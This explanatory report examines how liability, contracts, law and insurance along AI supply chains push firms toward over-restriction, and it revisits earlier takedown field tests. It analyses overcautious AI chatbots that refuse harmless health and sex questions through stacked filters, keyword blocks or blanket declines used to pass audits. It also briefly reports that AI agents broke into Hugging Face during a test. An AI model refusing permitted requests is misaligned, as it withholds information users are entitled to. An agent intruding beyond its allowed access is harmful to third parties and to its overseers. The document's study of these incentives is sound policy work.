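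The width of that range depends on the provider's share of revenue. If the provider received only a tenth, floors would backfire only between 1.9 and 2. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor below the unregulated level will backfire for any fixed split that gives both firms some revenue. In a numerical example with three deployers, a floor on the deployers alone lowered safety in two of the three products.

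In the paper, however, the firms bargain over the share after the regulator announces the rule and before either invests. In one worked example, the safety level is 0.5 without regulation and the regulator sets a floor of 0.49. If the firms choose the share that maximises their combined profit, the provider's share rises from 50% to almost 88%. The provider then supplies 0.245, nearly the same as the 0.25 it supplied without regulation. Safety still falls to the floor, but only by 2%. So a weak floor can still lower safety when the firms bargain, but it need not make the provider withdraw completely, as it did in the simpler example.

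Rules on both firms can have the opposite effect. In the example with r = 4, suppose the law requires the provider to reach 2 and the deployer to reach 4. Each firm contributes 2 units at a cost of 4 and receives 8 in revenue. Both earn 4 instead of 3, and safety doubles. The firms couldn't have achieved this by promising each other to invest more, because the deployer moves last and would have saved money by breaking its promise. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation here as a commitment device and suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

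### Competing deployers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing deployers and finds no backfiring. The deployers bear the cost of accidents, while the provider earns access fees. Both can pay for extra safety training.

In Tsoy's solution, deployers aim for a certain total level of safety and add whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the target is 100 and the provider supplies 30, they add 70. If a regulator makes the provider supply 50, they add 50 and the total doesn't change. If the provider has to supply 120, they add nothing and the total is 120. Deployers do less when the provider does more, but never by enough to reduce the total. A floor on the deployers has no effect if it is below 100, and a floor above 100 raises the total without reducing the provider's contribution.

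Tsoy's explanation for the difference from the backfiring game is that the game simplifies costs and does not model competition and bargaining directly. The order of moves probably matters too. In the backfiring game, the firms settle the revenue share before the provider invests, so once a floor binds, the provider gains nothing by supplying extra safety. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate fees after the provider has invested, so the provider can charge deployers for part of the money that a safer AI model saves them.

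The provider may still invest too little, because it collects only part of what its work is worth to deployers. Competition generally pushes deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If a rule is strict enough, the provider may leave the market or deployers may stop using the model, and either would restrict users more than any filter.

### What the models leave out

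Neither economic model includes false refusals. In the backfiring game, more safety always brings in more revenue. In a second version, firms also invest in performance, and safety effort can make performance more expensive, but a safer product still never loses a sale by refusing a harmless question. Tsoy assumes that safety investment doesn't make the model less useful. That assumption is reasonable for training that helps a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it fits a keyword list poorly.

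The stacking formula has the opposite weakness. It counts false refusals but leaves out what the filters cost, who pays for them and whether one firm relies on another.

The two kinds of model can therefore both be right about the same chain, because firms can cut back expensive forms of caution while adding cheap ones. Suppose the provider cuts back its careful safety training because the law now holds the deployer responsible. The deployer has to meet the standard alone, and the cheapest way may be to block every message that contains certain words. The product then becomes less safe and refuses more harmless questions.

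The models differ most clearly in how a firm's neighbours respond when liability pressure on that firm rises. If safety margins or lost context matter most, the firm becomes stricter with its customers, and they become stricter in turn. If firms treat safety as shared work, the neighbours do less. The stacking formula predicts how much each extra filter adds, but not how firms behave.

| Model | What it predicts | What would count against it |
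|---|---|---|
| Stacked errors | The finished product refuses more harmless requests than its strictest layer does alone, especially when the filters come from different developers | Extra layers add almost no false refusals |
| Safety margins | Each firm's rules are narrower than its supplier's, with the widest gaps where the supplier's rule is vague and a breach can end the account | Firms copy their suppliers' rules or loosen them |
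| Lost context | Firms with many customers in one account restrict or drop the riskier ones, and do so less once suppliers can block users individually | Identifying users makes no difference |
| Backfiring game | A moderate duty on deployers alone leads providers to do less, and overall safety may fall | Providers keep or strengthen their own safeguards |
| Tsoy's model | Deployers do less when providers do more, but overall safety doesn't fall | Deployers add restrictions when providers add them, or a new duty lowers overall safety |

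## Contracts, laws and insurance terms in the AI supply chain

If safety margins build up along a chain, each firm's written rules should allow less than its supplier's. Many of those rules are public, so anyone can compare them. But a contract shows only what a firm may do to its customers, not how often the firm does so.

### What model providers prohibit

An *acceptable use policy* lists what customers may not do with a service. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 model developers and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's had 46 and the startup Writer's had 14. Only eight policies restricted medical advice. These counts are a poor measure of strictness, because Klyman counted differently worded bans separately and one broad ban can cover more than ten narrow ones.

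The differences between suppliers' policies still matter to a deployer that uses several models. If it wants to be able to send any request to any model, it has to obey every supplier's policy. Its list of bans will then be longer than any single supplier's, even if it adds none itself.

In 2024 it was hard to learn how developers enforced these policies. Klyman cites a 2023 index of ten leading developers, in which three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users any justification for enforcement actions. The current policies explain somewhat more. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, offer customers an appeal. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that triggering an automatic block does not by itself mean a customer has broken the rules. Without that assurance, a deployer might add its own filter just to keep borderline questions from reaching Anthropic's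 filters.

A *flow-down clause* requires a customer to hold its own customers to the supplier's rules. Anthropic's policy covers people who reach its models through cloud companies and resellers, as well as the end users of products built on those models. A teenager typing into the charity's chatbot is subject to rules she has probably never seen. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement is similar and forbids customers to "permit" end users to break its policies. Both contracts call for pass-through, and neither tells the customer to write stricter rules than the provider's.

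Providers also loosen their rules for some customers. Klyman warned in 2024 that private contracts might differ from the public policies. OpenAI's public policy now allows case-by-case exceptions for approved partners. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for certain government customers, and it lets cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. A small charity is unlikely to benefit from any of these exceptions.

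### Who pays for a bad answer

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses if a third party sues. Anthropic indemnifies its business customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, and OpenAI does the same under its *Service terms* (2026). Neither indemnity covers a claim that a health answer injured someone.

For that kind of claim, the customer protects the provider. Under OpenAI's services agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI for third-party claims related to the customer's application, whether or not the customer broke a rule. Anthropic's narrower clause applies to claims related to what customers and users put into the model, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. But a lawyer could argue that any claim about an answer relates to the question that produced it. Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that the claim arises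 from its own misconduct or breach of contract.

Both companies also cap most of either party's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reports that the January 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement keeps this cap. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

Suppose the charity's software firm pays a provider $6,000 a year. If the provider breaks the contract and causes the firm $50,000 in direct losses, the firm can ordinarily recover no more than $6,000. If a user of the firm's chatbot wins $500,000 from the provider and the indemnity applies, the firm owes the provider all $500,000. This gives the firm a reason to be more careful than the provider. But if the firm has only $20,000 in assets, the provider can't collect the rest, and liability beyond that amount does little to make the firm more careful.

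The intellectual-property indemnities can also discourage customers from relaxing filters. OpenAI's doesn't apply if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filtering or safety features. Microsoft's copyright commitment for its Azure cloud similarly requires customers to use measures such as filters for copied text and for attempts to trick the model. A sexual-content filter has little to do with copyright, so the software firm should still be protected if it relaxes one, but a cautious lawyer might advise leaving every filter on.

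### Losing the account

Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules. It owes nothing for the resulting losses, but it must make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed. It may also suspend customers if one of its own vendors cuts it off, and it can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

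The penalties in OpenAI's agreement are more gradual. If an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user, and may do so itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. It may suspend the whole service if the customer violates its policies. It can end the contract for a material breach only if the customer fails to fix the breach within 30 days. For the software firm whose ten clients share one account, these terms make a risky client less dangerous to keep, as long as the firm responds quickly.

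OpenAI's earlier *Business terms* allowed it to suspend a customer to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability to us". The May 2025 agreement does not include this reference to OpenAI's liability. However, in its current usage policy, OpenAI still reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

These clauses make the lost-context problem possible because one user's conduct can endanger a whole account, but they aren't evidence that the problem is common. A provider's lawyers may ask for broad powers that its staff seldom use, and a deployer may not have read any of the clauses.

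### Resellers, routers and app platforms

A reseller can leave the provider's contract in place, copy its rules, or write its own. When Google began selling Claude through its Vertex cloud service, customers agreed directly to Anthropic's terms (Anthropic, 2024). This arrangement makes a rule less likely to change before it reaches the customer, because the customer reads the original.

Copying can also preserve a rule almost exactly. The reseller Carahsoft supplies OpenAI's agreement to US government buyers. That version's clause on changes to the service matches OpenAI's standard wording, with no new restriction, and adds a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues something the customer has paid for.

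A deployer's copy of its provider's usage policy can go out of date. Thomson Reuters, for example, hosts an older version of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* among its third-party restrictions. If a provider relaxes a rule and the deployer keeps enforcing the old copy, the deployer becomes stricter than its provider without deciding to.

OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many developers, avoids this problem by incorporating the developers' terms by reference. As ConductAtlas notes, the rules for its users can therefore change even when OpenRouter's own policy doesn't. This passes the developers' terms through unchanged, but customers must keep track of documents written by companies they may never deal with.

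Providers are also tightening control over who may resell access to their models. OpenAI now requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, though not for ordinary applications built on them. Anthropic forbids unapproved resale. A router that depends on this approval could therefore lose more from a customer's misconduct than that customer's monthly fee.

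The large cloud companies use technical controls as well as contracts. On Azure, Microsoft adds its own, including the default content filters described earlier. Customers can change the thresholds but need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off. A deployer that keeps the default settings therefore passes on Microsoft's restrictions as well as the model provider's.

For the outside models it sells on Bedrock, AWS relies more on the model developers' terms. Its indemnity for AI output covers Amazon's own models, so a customer who chooses another company's model has to rely on that company for protection. This arrangement and AWS's handling of human review for Fable 5 are both closer to pass-through than Microsoft's default filters are.

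On an app platform, the company that trained the model also controls which apps are distributed. OpenAI lets users build and share customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. The builder is solely responsible for the instructions and for any output based on them, while OpenAI may remove a GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* cover apps that connect outside services to ChatGPT. OpenAI may review, refuse or remove these apps but has no obligation to do so. The terms therefore allow it to be very strict with app makers or to leave most of the checking to them.

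### Following health advice through the documents

Suppose one user asks the charity's chatbot how emergency contraception works, and another says they missed two pills, had sex last night and want to know what to take. A general explanation answers the first, but a useful answer to the second depends on that user's circumstances.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025 banned "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. This did not prohibit a chatbot from explaining emergency contraception. For tailored advice, the policy was less clear because it didn't explain what involvement would be "appropriate". A nurse might have to approve each answer, or she might only need to write the guidance the chatbot follows.

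Many people misread this clause as a ban on health and legal answers. BusinessDay reported that the policy prohibited ChatGPT from giving medical, legal or financial advice that requires a professional licence, and that its answers would be limited to general principles. The report left out the exception for professional involvement. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*, OpenAI executives replied that the model's behaviour had not changed and that the policy consolidated existing limits.

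The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* also told businesses that people could still ask for medical and legal advice, and described the revision as an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* likewise presented such terms as a way for AI companies to shift responsibility to users. The episode shows how a restriction can grow without any firm in the chain tightening it. A deployer that relied on the headlines could have removed health answers that OpenAI still allowed.

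OpenAI's current wording prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This is looser for someone asking ChatGPT about her own health, since she isn't offering a tool to anyone. The software firm and the charity face much the same rule as before, and they also may not suggest that the bot holds professional credentials.

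OpenAI also states in its service terms that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. This statement of intended use does not ban health questions, but it sounds stricter than the usage policy, and a cautious lawyer at the software firm could read it as a ban.

Anthropic's policy is more detailed. It exempts general information, including how a treatment works, so the chatbot can answer the first question immediately. But if the bot recommends a medication to an individual, a qualified person must review the recommendation before she sees it, and she must know that AI helped produce it. With no nurse on duty at midnight, the contract with Anthropic doesn't allow the bot to tell the second user what to take, though it can explain the options in general terms and refer her to a pharmacist.

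Some of Anthropic's older wording was less clear about this exemption. A superseded Anthropic policy required a qualified professional to review "any content" provided to consumers in the uses it covered. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* clarified that the requirements for high-risk uses applied to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. These changes narrowed the rule for firms in the middle of the chain, but it still covered the charity's chatbot.

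In healthcare, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* restricts unsupervised automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights. Neither midnight question obviously involves such a decision. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of models for building health products, also forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine. The terms for these specialised models therefore limit medical advice more explicitly than this clause of the general policy does.

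| Document | Rule that affects the charity's chatbot | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policy, October 2025 | No tailored advice that requires a licence without professional involvement | Starting point |
| OpenAI usage policy, November 2026 | Same limit, for those who build or offer tools | Looser for individuals, about the same for deployers |
| OpenAI service terms | Services not intended for diagnosis or treatment | Stricter in tone, with no clear new ban |
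| Anthropic usage policy | Professional review of individual medical advice; general information exempt | More specific than OpenAI's rule, and stricter on review |
| Google general policy | Human supervision of certain harmful healthcare decisions | Looser on ordinary advice |
| Google policy for health models | No unlicensed practice of medicine | Stricter than Google's general clause |
| Microsoft default filters | Block sexual content at medium severity or above; no medical-advice category | Stricter on sex, nothing added on medicine |
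| OpenRouter policy | Incorporates the model developers' terms | Same |

The wording doesn't get steadily stricter from provider to deployer. The largest differences on medical advice are between rival providers, and the clearest example of a reseller adding to the terms concerns sexual content. This is some evidence against the safety-margin model, but the internal rules of the software firm and the charity, where margins might be widest, are usually private.

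A nervous firm could more easily misread some of the bans on other subjects as covering health information. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts. In context this is plainly about erotic material, but a firm could worry that it also covers an explanation of how a sexually transmitted infection spreads. Google's policy bans facilitating illegal activity and lists instructions for "accessing illegal or regulated substances" as an example. Prescription medicines are regulated substances, so a careless reader could think the rule covers legal ways to get contraception.

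### What the law assigns to each firm

Firms can settle by contract which of them pays the other, but a contract can't override everything a court or regulator may require. The EU's AI Act divides duties according to what each firm does. A company that provides a general-purpose model must give technical information to "downstream providers", the firms that build systems on it. The charity's software firm would probably be a downstream provider, while the charity would be a "deployer" in the Act's narrower sense.

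A firm takes on the heavier duties of a provider under the EU AI Act if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk. A chatbot that explains contraception is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that diagnoses infections might count as a medical device, which could make it high-risk.

The Act also gives the original provider a reason to write restrictive terms. If another firm turns the provider's system into a high-risk one, the provider normally has to cooperate and hand over information. It can avoid this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should make that change. A sentence ruling out medical use may therefore save the provider work, even if the provider does not intend to enforce it.

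The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Writing instructions for a chatbot falls far below this threshold, as does most fine-tuning (additional training on a smaller set of examples). Most small changes therefore don't make the downstream firm responsible for a whole model.

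The EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets rules for compensating people for damage caused by defective products, explicitly including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer.

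If several firms are liable for the same injury, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them. A contract can't limit what they owe her, so the 12-month caps don't reduce her compensation. The caps and indemnities may still determine how the firms split the cost afterwards. Under an exception in the directive, small software companies can agree in advance with the maker of the finished product that the maker won't seek repayment from them.

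It is unclear how much of this applies to a wrong health answer. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but its preamble states that information is not a product. A claimant might argue that the chatbot is the defective product and the wrong answer is a result of the defect. The defendant might compare the answer to a mistake in an e-book. Until courts decide, the model provider, the software firm and the charity will each have to guess at their liability.

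A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people sue AI firms for negligence. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed a link between the firm's fault and the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims for losses outside the product rules, such as discrimination or purely financial harm, still depend on each member state's law. The withdrawal avoided one source of liability pressure but left firms that operate across Europe without a common standard.

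The United States has no single equivalent. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI acted autonomously. The rule can apply at every level of the chain, although defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

American courts have also begun to consider suppliers' liability. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's claims over her son's death to proceed against Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot he had used, and against Google. The claims against Google proceeded partly on the theory that it had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court tested the theory. Even an untested theory can give a cloud host or model provider a reason to take more interest in what its customers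 build.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a shorter supply chain, with no reseller or outside deployer between the company and the harm. The state sued in November 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. A win for the state would raise the pressure on model providers, but it wouldn't settle what a provider owes when a customer's product causes the injury.

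### What insurers exclude

Insurance could reduce this pressure by paying for rare, expensive claims, but some insurers are moving to limit their cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, the basic cover that many businesses buy. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while another removes it only for harms such as defamation. Because the exclusions are optional, their existence doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

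The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. It is written for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The software firm can't regain this cover by adding a stricter filter, because its product still uses AI. The firm can only go without the insurance, buy separate cover or stop offering the chatbot. The exclusion may therefore do more to discourage whole products than to make existing ones refuse more questions.

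Specialist insurance can depend on how a firm controls its AI. The reinsurer Munich Re assesses a model's performance before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, links insurance to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes safeguards against harmful and out-of-scope answers. These requirements could reduce over-restriction if auditors also tested how often a product refuses harmless questions. If they test only for harmful answers, a company can pass more easily by having its chatbot decline every question about sex.

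## Takedown notices: test notices, real notices and interviews

Researchers can test how a firm reacts to liability pressure by complaining to it about lawful material and seeing what it removes. They have tested internet companies this way since 2003, under a system called *notice and takedown*. A host isn't liable for what its customers post until someone tells it the material is unlawful. It must then remove the material quickly or lose this protection, known as a safe harbour.

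The American version, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, covers only copyright. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) summarises the procedure. The complainant must identify the material exactly and act in good faith, and faces penalties for perjury. The host blocks the material and tells the customer. If the customer objects by sending a counter-notice, the host must restore the material within 14 business days. Hosts also need a policy on repeat infringers, as Goodyear notes, and this requirement lay behind the Cox v. Sony litigation.

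The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 covered every kind of illegal content but left the procedure to member states. Hosts had to act "expeditiously" once they knew of illegal material, but they did not have to ask for evidence or tell the customer. The European tests described here took place under this directive, before the EU added procedural rules in its Digital Services Act.

### What an abuse desk does

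Complaints go to a provider's abuse desk, the staff who deal with misuse of its service. At smaller companies the desk often has three people or fewer, according to *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a review of research on content removal. The desk typically checks whether the complaint is complete, contacts the customer, sets a deadline, and removes the page if the customer doesn't act or give a good answer.

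Often several firms stand between the complainant and the customer. Suppose the sexual-health charity rents its website from a web agency. The agency resells space on a hosting company's server, and the hosting company buys its connection from a network operator. Someone who claims to own the copyright in one of the charity's leaflets could write to any of them. Only the charity knows who wrote the leaflet, but a complaint sent to the network operator might pass through the host and the agency before the charity received it.

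Each firm may also keep some of the available time as a safety margin. If the network operator gives the host 48 hours, the host might give the agency 24 and the agency might give the charity 12. A volunteer who checks the charity's email once a day could easily miss that deadline.

Firms further from the customer also have cruder tools. *Intermediary Liability in India* (Dara 2011) points out that an internet access provider can't delete one comment from a web page and would have to block the whole page. A company that hosts a blog network may be able to act quickly only by switching off the whole network, as happened to Edublogs in 2012.

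Some firms reduce this risk by requiring complainants to first contact whoever is closest to the material. SIDN, the registry for Dutch .nl addresses, uses its *Notice-and-take-down request* form to tell complainants to contact at least the website's owner and the company that registered the address before contacting it. They must also attach the correspondence so that SIDN can judge whether they have tried hard enough.

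### The Liberty and Multatuli tests

In 2003, three Oxford researchers posted a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one hosted by a major British provider and the other by a major American one. The nineteenth-century book has long been out of copyright. They then complained to both providers in the name of a nonexistent "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation".

Ahlert (2004) reports in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* that the British provider took the chapter down almost immediately. The American provider asked for more information, including a statement that the complainant believed in good faith that the use was unauthorised. The researchers stopped there, so the test doesn't show whether the American provider would have removed the chapter if it had received the statement. According to Nas, the researchers thought it might have, because they saw no sign that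 its complaints department had looked at the page.

In 2004, Nas, who worked for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ran a larger version of the test with ten Dutch providers. The text was by Multatuli, the pen name of Eduard Douwes Dekker. Its opening line dated it to 1871, and it ended with a notice that it was in the public domain. The complaint came from the Hotmail address of a "legal advisor" to an invented E.D. Dekkers society and included no evidence that the society existed or owned anything.

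Seven of the ten providers removed the text. The hosting company Yourhosting took three hours to remove it and told the complainant that it normally required written proof but had made an exception. Another host, iFast, sent the complainant its customer's address, phone number and date of birth unprompted.

The other three providers kept the page online for different reasons. UPC distrusted the Hotmail address and asked for proof that the society existed. Freeler never dealt with the complaint. Only XS4ALL showed signs of having read the page, and its lawyer replied that the author had died in 1887 and his copyright had expired. Nas had worked for XS4ALL and still advised it, but reports giving it no special treatment.

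A formal procedure alone did not help much. XS4ALL had developed a questionnaire for complainants during a long legal fight with the Church of Scientology, and two other providers, Planet Internet and Demon, used almost the same one. Nas returned it to both with a false address, the phone number of Rotterdam City Hall and no new arguments. Unlike XS4ALL, neither provider checked the answers before telling its customer to remove the page.

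The 70% removal rate is rough. With only ten providers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 90%, and Nas did not choose the providers at random. The test was also designed so that the supposed customer never replied. LaDot, one of the seven providers that removed the page, had told the complainant to go to the police or to court if the customer claimed to have permission, so a reply making that claim might have kept the page online.

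Erickson and Kretschmer (2020), in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, object that abuse desk staff can't be expected to recognise a literary text that is out of copyright. This is fair as a general point about copyright, but it is weaker against the Multatuli test, where staff only had to read the first or last line of the page. Their stronger objection is that the tests don't show how often people send false complaints in real life.

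The Liberty test can't isolate the effect of American law, because it compared only one British firm with one American firm and responses can vary widely under the same law. The ten Dutch providers all worked under one law, and their responses ranged from removal within three hours to a lawyer's refusal. American law may still have contributed to the difference in the Liberty test, since Erickson and Kretschmer suggest that required statements of good faith may deter abuse.

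The American procedure hasn't ended false complaints. In Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024), one target describes how someone copied his article onto a fake website and then told Google that the original infringed the copy. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* reported in April 2026 that a false notice had briefly removed a news story about a marketing firm. These are individual cases, but they show that someone willing to make a false declaration can still get lawful material removed.

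### Seven notices in India

India's 2011 rules gave intermediaries 36 hours to act on complaints. The rules covered much more than copyright, including any material that was "disparaging" or might "harm minors in any way". Dara sent flawed notices to seven prominent companies, which the study does not name, and judged that six over-complied.

| Company | Target of the notice | Main defect | Result |
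|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Three websites about gambling | Identified no particular page and no injury | Removed every page of all three sites |
| News site | One comment on a regional independence movement | Called ordinary political opinion hateful and defamatory | Removed all 15 comments on the article |
| News site with a search box | One comment on legalising gambling | Treated a policy opinion as encouragement to gamble | Removed eight comments |
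| Web portal | The same three gambling websites | Same as for the search engine | Rejected the notice, but the links disappeared |
| Another search engine | The same three gambling websites | Same as for the search engine | Denied responsibility, then removed the links after a week |
| Online shop | A brand of nappies | Gave no evidence that the nappies harm babies | Refused and threatened legal action |
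| Another news site | Two comments on the regional movement | Called ordinary political opinion hateful and defamatory | Removed both comments |

The movement sought a separate state of Telangana within India, so "independence" here means independence from the state of Andhra Pradesh. Without any request from Dara, the first news site also removed a comment that only asked whether students were involved in the violence.

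Two of the three gambling-related websites offered online gambling, which Indian law may have prohibited, but they also had sections for games of skill, such as chess, without prize money. The third site only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. The first search engine removed all of this material even though its lawyers had replied that the rules did not apply to search engines.

The two news sites provide the clearest evidence of amplification in these tests because they removed extra comments that the complainant had not asked them to remove, 14 on one site and seven on the other. A host that deletes only the lawful comment named in a complaint is also over-restricting, but it does no more than the complainant asked. Fear of liability is a likely reason for the extra deletions, although deleting a block of comments may also have been quicker than reading them.

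The news site with a search box also received a complaint about one of its own articles on gambling. It defended the article as "viewpoints expressed on a public issue" and kept it online, but deleted users' opinions on the same subject. Balkin's theory predicts this, because a publisher has more reason to defend its own journalism than a user's comment.

Seven companies are too few to estimate how often Indian intermediaries over-complied, and Dara could not reveal how the study selected them. Dara also did the work on a policy fellowship named after Google, which has an interest in lighter takedown duties. The study gives a detailed record of each notice and reply, so its individual results are easier to trust than its overall rate of over-compliance.

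### Tests of automated systems

Abuse desk staff may now see only a small share of complaints, because large platforms use software to compare uploads with known copyrighted works. In *Black Box Tinkering* (2017), Perel and Elkin-Koren tested such systems on Israeli websites by uploading pairs of clips made for the purpose. One clip might combine original footage with copyrighted music, and the other would contain only the footage. They tracked whether each website blocked the upload, removed it after a complaint, and told the uploader.

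According to Erickson and Kretschmer's summary of the results, a quarter of the video-sharing sites and 10% of the image-sharing sites filtered material at upload. After a complaint about infringing material, half of the video sites and 12.5% of the image sites removed it. The study also found that some websites removed lawful material on request.

In these results, many websites did too little about infringing material, at least from a copyright owner's point of view, while others removed material that infringed nothing. Most of the field tests couldn't detect under-enforcement, because their complaints concerned only lawful material. The percentages for image sites may each represent a single website, since 12.5% is one in eight, so they are weak evidence about image sites in general.

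### Letting creators contest a removal

Field tests can't easily change the penalties a firm faces. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, changed penalties in a laboratory, with participants who played for real money. In the 2018 version that Erickson and Kretschmer describe, the participants were 80 university students in the Netherlands.

Some students played providers and others played creators. A provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a valid solution, which represented judging whether content was lawful with limited time and knowledge. The creator had longer to study the maze, to reflect that authors know more about their own work than providers do. In the basic game, providers tended to remove too much, and creators tended not to object.

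The researchers then added an independent body to settle disputes. A creator could pay a deposit to contest a removal. If she won, she got it back and the provider paid the cost. Over repeated rounds, the rate of wrong removals fell from 35% to 19%, largely because creators were willing to use the procedure, which made it costly for providers to remove too much.

The earlier example of a host that removes anything with more than a 0.01% chance of being unlawful shows why this might work. If the host had to pay $10 whenever a customer successfully contested a removal, and customers contested half of wrongful removals, each wrongful removal would cost it $5 on average. Its threshold would then rise to about 0.5%, the level the public would choose. But if customers contested only one wrongful removal in a thousand, the expected cost would be one cent, and the threshold would hardly move.

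The 35% in the experiment is not an estimate of how often real platforms make mistakes, because Fiala and Husovec designed the game to reproduce the incentives that lead to over-removal, and legal questions, unlike mazes, may not have a right answer. The experiment provides better evidence on the direction of the effect, which is that providers make fewer wrongful removals when they face a penalty for them.

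Real users seem to object less often than this remedy would require. Film studios in the Motion Picture Association of America received eight counter-notices after sending complaints about more than 25 million web addresses, according to figures from 2013 in *Facts and Where to Find Them*. The chapter takes such low rates as a sign that wrongful removals go unchallenged. Some probably do, but many of the studios' complaints may have concerned plain copies of films, which few people would defend.

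Two surveys listed by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society differ on how readily users contest removals. When Jon Penney gave 1,296 people hypothetical scenarios, only 34% said they would contest a removal they believed was wrong. In a French government survey, 58% of users who had had an upload blocked said they contested the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded, so about a third of these most recent blocks were reversed. The French users may have needed only to click a button on the platform, which is much less daunting than sending a legal declaration to a copyright owner.

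### What providers told interviewers

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the most detailed study of how the American system works in practice. It combines three studies. For the first, the researchers surveyed and interviewed more than three dozen people and organisations, including 29 online service providers and six senders of large numbers of notices.

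Many providers, including smaller companies, received relatively few notices and had a person read each one. Others received more than 10,000 a year and processed most of them automatically. A few went further than the law required, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly.

Many of the smaller companies admitted removing material when they weren't sure the complaint was valid, because they feared liability. These admissions are useful evidence of motive, which the test notices could only suggest. Providers also described people using complaints to harass competitors, settle personal disputes or silence critics. But providers have an interest in describing the law as burdensome, and the researchers could not check each account against a record of what the company had removed.

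The interviews also show that extra restriction can have causes other than a nervous employee. A company may filter uploads to avoid a flood of notices, to please copyright owners it does business with, or to save money on staff.

### How many real notices are questionable

For their second study, Urban and colleagues drew a random sample from more than 100 million removal requests that Google's web search received over six months. Most such requests came from automated systems. The researchers found questionable legal claims in 28% of the sample. In 4.2%, the targeted material was unrelated to the work the sender claimed to own. One request on behalf of the musician Usher targeted a film of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Fall of the House of Usher*. If the sample is representative, Google received about 4.5 million mismatched requests in those six months.

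The third study looked at notices sent to Google's image search, a larger share of which came from individuals. The researchers had serious doubts about 70% of the requests. But one person had sent 52% of the sample, and among everyone else's requests the figure was 38%.

A questionable notice does not always lead to a wrongful removal. Google may have rejected the request, or the material may have been unlawful even though the sender made a mistake in the paperwork. A judge may also disagree with a researcher about what counts as fair use. A notice that looks valid can also be false, as the Multatuli complaint would have been if its sender had claimed a more recent text. The share of wrongful removals could therefore be higher or lower than 28%.

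Research by Daniel Seng, summarised by Erickson and Kretschmer, shows how large this gap can be. Seng found three cases in which senders repeatedly named a company's employee as the copyright owner. Together they affected 380,379 requests. Google complied with more than 90% of these, so it missed a basic error hundreds of thousands of times. But the removals may still have been correct if the company owned the works.

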